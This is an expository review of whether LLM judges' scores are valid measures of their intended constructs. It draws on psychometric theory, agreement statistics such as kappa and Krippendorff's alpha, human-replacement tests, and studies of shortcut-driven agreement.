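# Do LLM judges measure what they are meant to measure? The validity of their scores and the effect of training domain

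## What an LLM judge does and what makes a score valid

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare texts. The texts may come from another model, such as a chatbot's replies, or from people, such as school essays or transcripts of counselling sessions. Developers adopted LLM judges because open-ended writing has no single correct wording that a simple program could check for, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three main uses: measuring a model's performance, giving feedback that improves a model, and labelling or generating data.

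An LLM judge might give a reply 8 out of 10 for accuracy, but the score could instead reflect the reply's length and confident tone. Psychologists call a test score valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and most of the vocabulary below comes from them.

### From an answer to a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges, and it includes its prompts in full. In one case, a user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, answers by repeating that the money supply grows. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on LLaMA, writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

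To score Vicuna's answer alone, a program pastes the question and the answer into a template. The template contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and give a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format. The judge model generates its reply as it would for any other prompt, and the program extracts the rating. Zheng and colleagues call this single-answer grading, while others call it pointwise scoring.

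In a pairwise comparison, the template holds two answers, and the verdict is A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this form for the bond question, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer, calling it relevant and accurate. Vicuna's answer was plainly the better one, but it was not accurate. It says mortgage and credit-card rates go up when the central bank buys bonds, whereas such purchases raise bond prices and so tend to push interest rates down. GPT-4's output would therefore count as a success for someone ranking the two chatbots, but not for someone checking whether Vicuna gets its economics right.

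Pairwise comparison takes more work as the number of models grows, since twenty models make 190 pairs. It is also open to position bias, a tendency to favor the answer in a particular position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. To correct for this, they ran both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Single-answer grading avoids position bias, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its ratings are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. When a question has a right answer, either method can give it to the judge as a reference. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

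Many later set-ups replace the loose list of qualities with a rubric, the written criteria that a rater or judge applies. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a data set of questions on European financial regulation, three judges each receive the rubric, the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. For each of four dimensions (accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality), they return one sentence of reasoning and a whole-number score. The overall score is the average of the four, so a point lost on accuracy lowers it as much as a point lost on coherence. This equal weighting is a judgement about what quality means, and a bank's lawyers might disagree with it.

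*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) uses rubric criteria both to score a single answer from 1 to 5 and to choose between two answers. In the pairwise task, it counts a tie or an unreadable reply as an error. A study that left those cases out could report higher accuracy for the same judge.

### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

GPT-4 in the bond example is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model given only instructions. The prompt can also include example verdicts, which don't change the model itself. Three of them raised GPT-4's consistency under swapping from 65.0% to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

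A fine-tuned judge is a model trained further on examples of scoring. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes several, including PandaLM, which was trained on verdicts by GPT-3.5, and JudgeLM, which was trained on verdicts by GPT-4. To build another, Prometheus, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with a description for every score from 1 to 5, and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on the resulting 100,000 examples to produce the feedback first and then the score. They used the same number of examples for each score and aimed for responses of similar length across scores, so that the judge would not learn to favor one score or to treat length as a sign of quality.

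GPT-4 wrote each of those 100,000 responses to match a target score it was given, so the scores are not ratings in the usual sense. Prometheus therefore learned what GPT-4 produces when asked for a 2 or a 4. That may be close to what a careful person would call a 2 or a 4, but we can't tell from the training data alone.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Constructs are the qualities that scores are supposed to measure, such as originality, factual accuracy and counselling skill. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as an attribute of people that psychologists postulate and expect to see reflected in test performance. With an LLM judge, the attribute usually belongs to a text. Cronbach and Meehl hold that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever they have no outside criterion that they accept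 as entirely adequate. Originality has no answer key like the one researchers can use to check a judge that marks sums.

Their worked example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. In the example, further studies show that X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. The whole pattern of correlations supports the anxiety interpretation, and even a much higher correlation with sweating would not have been enough on its own.

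Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this vocabulary to computational systems. They call the step from a construct to a procedure that yields numbers its operationalization, and they warn that computer scientists often confuse the two. For an LLM judge, the model, prompt, rubric and scale together make up the operationalization. Papers can operationalize the same construct in quite different ways. SummEval is a benchmark of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and its designers asked raters to judge the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three later papers that used LLM judges on SummEval to score what all three called fluency. One used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling, punctuation and word choice to the definition, another tried a scale up to 100, and a third gave no definition.

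Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions, raters or equivalent forms. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading and using a score as a measure of its construct. Height, the simplest example in Jacobs and Wallach, is enough to show how they come apart. Write each reading as

reading = true height + systematic error + random error

Random error, such as that from a tilted ruler or coarse marks, averages out over many readings. But if a nurse measures people in their shoes, a man in 4 cm heels comes out 4 cm too tall every time. His readings are highly reliable, and repeating them will never reveal the error. The order of heights would still be right if everybody wore the same shoes, but when the shoes differ, the ranking depends partly on footwear.

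Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found some that were consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect repetition. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21: when every pair was shown in both orders, the share of wins for the first slot differed from one half by 0.192. Its near-perfect repetition may not mean much, because every judge ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who test judges with paired edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the extreme case of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but does not measure temperature.

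In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out part of the construct. An LLM judge of factual accuracy has this fault if it checks names and dates but not whether a cited source supports the claim. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary with something outside the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in prose so difficult that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Scores can also be too high, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. For LLM judges, the likely sources of irrelevant variance are the length, formatting and order of the answers. Messick describes this variance as reliable, so repeating the assessment does not reveal it. He also thinks both faults are present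 in all assessments, so evaluating a judge means asking how large they are.

What counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematics might be irrelevant to a measure of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader "mathematical power" in American teaching standards. Similarly, the length of a response should not affect a score for accuracy but may well be part of a score for thoroughness. Messick therefore treats validity as a property of what a score means rather than of the test itself, and Michael Kane's argument-based approach applies this idea to each use of a score.

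Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for validity into seven aspects and say that validity is a matter of degree. Content validity concerns whether the procedure covers the whole construct. Scores should correlate with valid measures of the same construct (convergent validity), be distinct from measures of other constructs (discriminant validity) and predict what the construct should predict (predictive validity). The remaining aspects are whether the scores look plausible, whether they support known hypotheses about the construct, and what the consequences of using them are.

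Their most telling case is from American healthcare. Software selected patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more were sicker and needed more care. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same past needs because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. An engineer who compared predicted with actual costs could still have found the software accurate.

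The usual check on an LLM judge is whether its scores agree with those of human raters. This is evidence of convergent validity, but Jacobs and Wallach require that the other measure itself have established validity. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point earlier about psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity", which might be no more valid than the test under study. They also allow that an instrument can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first accepted the thermometer because it matched their sense of hot and cold. The mercury then proved steadier than that sense, and a physical theory explained why it rose, so people now trust the thermometer over touch. An LLM judge might in principle become more trustworthy than its human raters in the same way, but it would need similar evidence that its scores are steadier than theirs and a theory that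 explains them.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose that a person and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Human fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of identical verdicts, here 75 + 5, or 80%. A judge that passed everything without reading it would also reach 80%.

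Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction with unfair coins. Imagine that both raters toss a coin for every answer, and that the human's coin lands on "pass" 80% of the time and the judge's 90%. Both land on "pass" with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and both on "fail" with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so chance agreement is 0.74. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

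kappa = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything would get 0. The judge in the table is weak at detecting failures, since it failed only 5 of the 20 answers that the human failed.

Kappa is harder to interpret when one verdict is very rare. If two raters each flag 2 answers in 100 as unsafe, and never the same ones, they agree on 96% but their kappa is slightly below zero. With so few flags, it is hard to tell poor judging from chance. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) calls chance correction irrelevant where the true label is known. Balanced accuracy instead averages the judge's success rates on the two classes,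 which for the table gives (75/80 + 5/20) / 2, or 59%, against 50% for random guessing. This approach assumes that the human verdicts are correct, which is in doubt for constructs like originality.

A published gap between percent agreement and kappa may reflect more than chance agreement. Norman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of expert verdicts on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they take to be about one third. But that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage also leaves out pairs that the human rater called a tie, which presumably explains much of the remaining gap.

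Scores on a scale need other statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1, and Spearman correlation does the same for rank order. Kim and colleagues' headline result for Prometheus is a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human raters. Neither statistic changes if one rater scores every answer lower by the same amount. If a person gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, both correlations are 1, although they never give the same score to an answer.

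Weighted kappa keeps the chance correction and gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, quadratic weights give 0.94 of full credit for a gap of one point, 0.75 for two, 0.44 for three and nothing for four. Linear weights give 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and nothing. The quadratic form also has a simple equivalent:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

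For the harsh judge, the observed figure is 4 and the expected figure is about 5.33, so kappa is 0.25. The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, the same ratings by patients and physical therapists gave 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends quadratic weights for reliability studies and linear weights for agreement studies. It also recommends publishing the distribution of scores, because weighted kappa depends on it.

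Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For pass-or-fail verdicts, expected disagreement is what would occur if all raters passed answers at random at their combined pass rate (85% in the table), with a small correction for sample size. Alpha for the table is 0.22. The statistic is useful because it also works with more than two raters and with ordered or numerical scales. Like every statistic here, it rises when raters share a mistake. If the person and the judge both favor long answers, that shared preference will make them agree more often.

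### Three meanings of "training domain"

A judge's training domain consists of the subjects, tasks, authors and rating scheme in the data it learned from. In practice, the phrase can refer to three different bodies of data.

The model acquired its language and its knowledge of economics or medicine during general training. This training often includes a later stage in which developers train the model on people's preferences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues cite this stage as one reason such models already align well with human preferences. Even a prompted judge has therefore been trained on something like examples of judging, though outsiders can seldom inspect them.

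Judging examples are the data used to train a fine-tuned judge to score. For Prometheus, they are the 100,000 responses with feedback from GPT-4. A prompted judge has no judging examples, apart from any example verdicts in its prompt.

Calibration examples are texts with human ratings that researchers use to convert a judge's raw scores into the rating they want to predict. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), judges score separate aspects of simulated sessions, and a statistical model fitted to experts' ratings predicts an expert's overall rating from those scores. The language model that acts as judge need not change. The researchers test the statistical model on a domain that was not used to fit it, and each domain has 53 to 85 sessions.

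The same failure can need different repairs, depending on which data are at fault. A judge that scores doctors' consultations badly may know too little medicine, or it may have learned to score from chatbot answers, or the formula that converts its scores may come from ratings of school essays, in which case more medical knowledge would not help. Transfer means accurate scoring on subjects, tasks or authors that were absent from the judging and calibration examples. Researchers can usually list those examples, but they can rarely show that a topic was absent from a model's general training.

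## The view that agreement with human raters is enough

Suppose three teachers mark the same essays and often differ by a grade, and their school accepts a mark from any of them. If a language model agrees with each teacher as closely as the teachers agree with one another, the school has little reason to refuse the model's grades.

Open-ended qualities such as helpfulness have no answer key, so human judgement is the accepted standard. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) go further in *AltRA-Test*, holding that human judgement defines the correct label in such tasks. Individual raters also often disagree with the majority of their own panel. On this view, it would be unfair to demand more of an LLM judge than of a person, so a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can replace a rater.

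### Where the 80% figure comes from

This view goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Six chatbots answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The raters' instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt, but raters could skip up to five questions if unsure.

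Agreement here means the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Agreement between humans is the same probability for two different people. If GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, it counted as a tie.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
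| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The headline figure depends on leaving out ties, which removed over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. This can make a weak judge look better, because its unstable verdicts are counted as ties and then dropped. Zheng and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. With ties left out, Claude-v1 agreed with those users 84% of the time and GPT-4 87%. With ties counted, the figures were 53% and 64%. Still, GPT-4 was about level with people on MT-Bench under both methods, so the claim of parity doesn't depend on how ties are treated. None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement.

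The figure also depends on which chatbots the study compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer choosing between two similar versions of one chatbot should probably expect agreement closer to 70%.

A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, just by giving the most common answer. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out and add a comparison with the majority vote. On the first question, with ties left out, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time and individual people matched it 90%. With ties counted, the figures were 67% and 81%. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority,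 which raises the human figures.

Some of the disagreement may come from human error. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This somewhat supports trusting the judge, but a fluent explanation can persuade people and still be wrong, as GPT-4's was in the bond example.

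### Human agreement as a pass mark

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used human agreement as a pass mark for judges. They tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions from six data sets. Three trained annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the judges did the same. The mean kappa between annotators was 0.801, which is high, probably because comparing an answer with a reference leaves less room for opinion than deciding which chatbot is more helpful.

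A judge first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average scores, and 36 did. The researchers then averaged each judge's kappas with the three annotators and compared the result with the human figures:

z = (judge's kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of human kappas

A judge counts as "human-like" if z lies between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 fell below −1. GPT-4o was among the nine, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728.

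The sorting is inexact. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and the published z-scores don't follow from the mean of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that mean, but a z-score of +0.61. Han and colleagues say that the human figures change with the judge in the group, although their formula uses only pairs of humans. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 even though Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. A total of 33 judges would have been classed as human-like if the cut-off had been the conventional 1.96 instead of 1.

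The test also measures only how much a judge agrees with people, so a judge could have the same kappa as a person but disagree on quite different answers. Han and colleagues suggest that the four super-consistent judges may find the right answer more reliably than individual people do, or may ignore subtleties that divide people for good reason. Their benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right.

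Other researchers run a smaller check before using a judge for another purpose. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied how well language models tuned on one subject handle another, using OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the judge. To check the judge, they took 60 pairs of answers from each of two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary. Three volunteers per forum chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The percentages leave out ties.

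| | Judge with each volunteer | Average of the three | Volunteers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskEngineers | 78.0%, 72.5%, 61.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| AskCulinary | 75.0%, 80.0%, 61.8% | 72.3% | 77.2% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is plausible, but with at most 60 pairs, each volunteer's percentage has a margin of error of ten points or more, so the check could easily miss a real gap. The volunteers' average kappas with each other were only 0.25 and 0.30, so a judge could match that level without agreeing closely with anyone. Other studies have made the same kind of comparison with lawyers and physicians.

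### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the most careful form of the replacement argument. Its test gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge may replace human annotators. The paper recommends using at least three people and a random sample of 50 to 100 items. With annotators called Anna, Ben and Carla, the test works as follows.

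1. Set Anna aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as Anna. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the judge did at least as well as Anna, and the proportion on which Anna did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
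3. Subtract a margin from Anna's proportion, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check that the judge's proportion is higher than Anna's reduced one by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat the process for Ben and Carla, and correct for running several tests, so that on average at most 5% of the judge's wins are false.
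6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge is closer to Ben and Carla on 20, Anna is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge's proportion is 0.75 and Anna's is 0.80. If the three annotators are experts, the margin reduces Anna's figure to 0.60, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.014. If the results for Ben and Carla are similar, the judge passes, although it did slightly worse than each annotator. If the three are crowd-workers, Anna's figure falls only to 0.70, the p-value is about 0.23, and the judge fails.

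Whether a judge passes therefore depends heavily on the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every judge passed on nearly every data set with a margin above 0.3, and nearly every judge failed with one below 0.05. They give judges the largest margin against experts, even though experts' labels are the most trustworthy, because experts are expensive and reliable annotators are harder to match. They also warn that someone could choose weak annotators to help a judge pass, so they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with each other alongside the result.

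They tested six models on ten data sets. Without example verdicts in the prompt, all six passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, the source of the 80% claim. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items and won against none of the three experts. The sample had only 120 items with about two annotators each, so setting one annotator aside usually left a single person to compare with. A judge may fail only because there is too little data, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse than the experts.

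On SummEval, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with people's scores of the six judges, only 0.12, but it did at least as well as the excluded annotator on 62% of items on average, more than any other judge. This happened because of consistency, one of the four qualities scored. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral, which also gave mostly top scores, passed the test for that quality. A judge can therefore match people by giving the most common score, even if it cannot tell good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and giving rare scores more weight.

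Omar and colleagues have since devised a test that does not require the same people to label every item. It replaces one of three human labels per item with the judge's label and measures the panel's agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the existing disagreement. If alpha is 0.60, for example, the disagreement is 0.40 and the permitted fall is 0.04. They tested 18 models on 20 data sets covering text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and data set, or 95 with the best prompt for each. In 49 of the 71, the judge's label raised the panel's agreement.

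One of their data sets, of everyday photographs, has independent correct labels, so it can show whether passing is related to accuracy. People were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for relying on agreement when people are usually right, though recognizing a photograph is much easier than rating an essay's originality.

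### What the view assumes

The first assumption is that the human raters measure the construct. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by their measure, always gives the majority's label, or the average for numerical scores, so it is wrong whenever the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues concede that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people. The assumption is safest when the construct is human preference itself, which is what Zheng and colleagues set out to measure, and needs much more support when the construct is factual accuracy or expert skill.

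Karouzos and colleagues noticed that models tuned on the engineering forum often answered cooking questions as an engineer would, and that their judge still rated the answers helpful. When they told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong field's style, one such model's win rate against the human reference answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The human check could hardly have revealed the problem, because the volunteers needed no knowledge of cooking and answered only a general question about helpfulness.

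The view also assumes that agreement on the sample carries over to new material. Even within a single data set, agreement on one question may not extend to the next. In Calderon and colleagues' data on skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the test for color-related features, but the models did poorly on shape. In another data set, on emotional support for queer young people, every model passed for sensitivity but failed for four of the other nine qualities. The researchers therefore advise a separate test for each domain, but admit this may be impractical when there are hundreds of domains.

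Supporters of this view can reply that human grading rests on the same assumptions. Schools rarely prove that their examiners measure writing ability, and they don't test the examiners again every time the essay topic changes. If the human raters measure the wrong thing, their scores are wrong too, and replacing a rater with an LLM judge doesn't make the scores any worse.

This is a good answer to someone who trusts the panel but rejects a judge that matches it. It is a weaker defense of the scores themselves, since the panel's assumptions still need evidence. It also supports replacing one rater better than replacing all of them, because three people's personal biases partly cancel out in an average, while a single judge can repeat the same bias across a million answers. On new material, people and the judge may begin to make different mistakes, and their agreement on the old material does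 little to predict this.

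## The view that a judge can agree with people without measuring the construct

Suppose careful fact-checkers mark 50 answers as accurate and 50 as inaccurate. Of the accurate answers, 45 sound confident, as do 5 of the inaccurate ones. A judge that passes every confident answer and fails the rest will match the fact-checkers on 90 of the 100 answers. Its kappa is 0.80, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other in Han and colleagues' benchmark. A second judge that checks the facts, but wrongly passes 5 answers and wrongly fails 5, has the same agreement and kappa.

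Now suppose a new chatbot always sounds confident and is right half the time. The first judge passes every answer, so its agreement falls to 50% and its kappa to 0, while the second judge's agreement can stay the same. The original figures could not have distinguished the two judges, even with more answers of the same kind or a third judge that also relied on tone.

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) uses the word "shortcut" for a way of agreeing with people without measuring the construct. It discusses language models that label texts for social scientists, and argues that agreement with human labels shows only that the model is a reliable labeller. Pita's clearest example comes from McCoy and colleagues, who trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words.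 On test items where this gives the wrong answer, such as "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", the models scored below 10%. Guessing would give 50%, and expert annotators scored 97%.

People and models can also share a mistake. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to score transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction, and checked the scores against whether the pair exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's scores correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. ChatGPT and the human raters had both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. The study shows how a shared mistake produces agreement, but not that it can produce enough to persuade many people to trust a judge.

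### Four assumptions behind the use of judges

In a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before checking their validity. They review widely cited papers and identify four assumptions: that judges can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they can work at scale, and that they are cheap.

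The first assumption rests on correlations with human scores, which are only as good as those scores. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that researchers often gave raters vague instructions or didn't define the quality they were rating. Their example is SummEval, whose human raters saw five summaries side by side. Later studies had LLM judges score one summary at a time or compare two, and one prompt described the lowest score for fluency as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. If a judge's scores correlate with SummEval's despite these changes, it is hard to tell which quality both sets of scores reflect.

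They challenge the second assumption with evidence that models often apply their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. A judge's explanations don't establish which definition it used, because researchers have tested whether these explanations are coherent and consistent, but not whether they reflect how the judge reached its score. On contested subjects such as hate speech, judges also tend to agree with each other more than people do, which can hide disagreement about the construct.

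Scale causes trouble when developers use the same kind of judge both to train a model and to test it, because a higher score may only mean that the model has learned to produce what the judge scores highly. On cost, Chehbouni and colleagues compare LLM judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers praised as cheap and scalable before finding that the quality of its data had declined. Their paper also considers lost work for human raters and the energy that models use. These are good reasons to hesitate before using a judge, though a judge that put people out of work could still measure fluency well. They count towards validity if validity includes consequences, as it does for Jacobs and Wallach.

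The paper reports no new experiment, and its first argument counts against human evaluation as much as against LLM judges. The claim that judges confuse criteria is the easiest to test.

### Overall verdicts and rubric scores

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this view on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. A judge compares a chatbot's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gives an overall verdict on a five-point scale. It is instructed not to mix the criteria.

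Their first diagnostic, schematic adherence, measures how far the overall verdict follows from the five scores. They fit a formula of this kind to all of a judge's verdicts:

overall verdict = constant + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

They then calculate the share of the variation in the verdicts that the formula explains. They also test a second version that adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. They use whichever version explains more of the variation and count the rest as unexplained.

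| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate how far the judges strayed from their instructions. The judges were also told to consider how much each criterion matters for the question. A judge that puts correctness first for a mathematics problem and style first for a poem follows this instruction, but a single formula for all questions would leave some of that variation unexplained. Still, this is unlikely to account for a figure near 90%. All four models are also far weaker than the best judges available in late 2026.

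The second diagnostic, psychometric validity, combines several statistics that show whether a judge's scores on one criterion are consistent and distinct from its scores on the others. One of them compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

ratio = average correlation between two criteria / √(average correlation within the first × average correlation within the second)

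If correctness scores on different questions correlate at 0.60, as do style scores, and correctness correlates with style at 0.54, the ratio is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. That is above the usual limit of 0.85, so the two criteria are hard to tell apart. Across the four judges, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Conciseness was more distinct, but partly because the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

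A better chatbot may really be more correct, more complete and better written, so high correlations between a judge's scores for these qualities don't prove that the judge confuses them. Human scores for the same answers would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Feuer and colleagues compared only LLM judges.

They also object to the benchmark's final step, which converts verdicts into Elo-style ratings that place every chatbot on one scale according to its wins and losses. After this conversion, the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variation, and the ranking looks very stable. Some of that is legitimate, because combining hundreds of verdicts removes random noise. But it wouldn't remove a consistent preference for, say, a certain style, and a reader who sees only the ranking couldn't detect that preference.

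### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

One of the statistics in the second diagnostic is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items ranks whatever is being scored. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines its version for yes-or-no items, known as KR-20. For a checklist of K items:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total scores)

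The KR-20 formula has no term for the judge. KR-20 is high when total scores vary widely, as they do when some answers meet nearly every item and others almost none. It is low when all the answers are about equally good, even if the scorer is perfect.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist. Zhu chose which items each answer would satisfy, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of items. The table compares Haiku with a scorer that makes no errors. The middle two statistics assume that an answer must satisfy at least six items to pass.

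| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| Correct pass-or-fail decisions (same pass mark) | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of deciding correctly, though it looks like one. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a longer list and estimates whether an answer would deserve the same result on the whole list. This estimate is useful to an exam board choosing questions, but here it is slightly higher for the judge than for a scorer that makes no mistakes.

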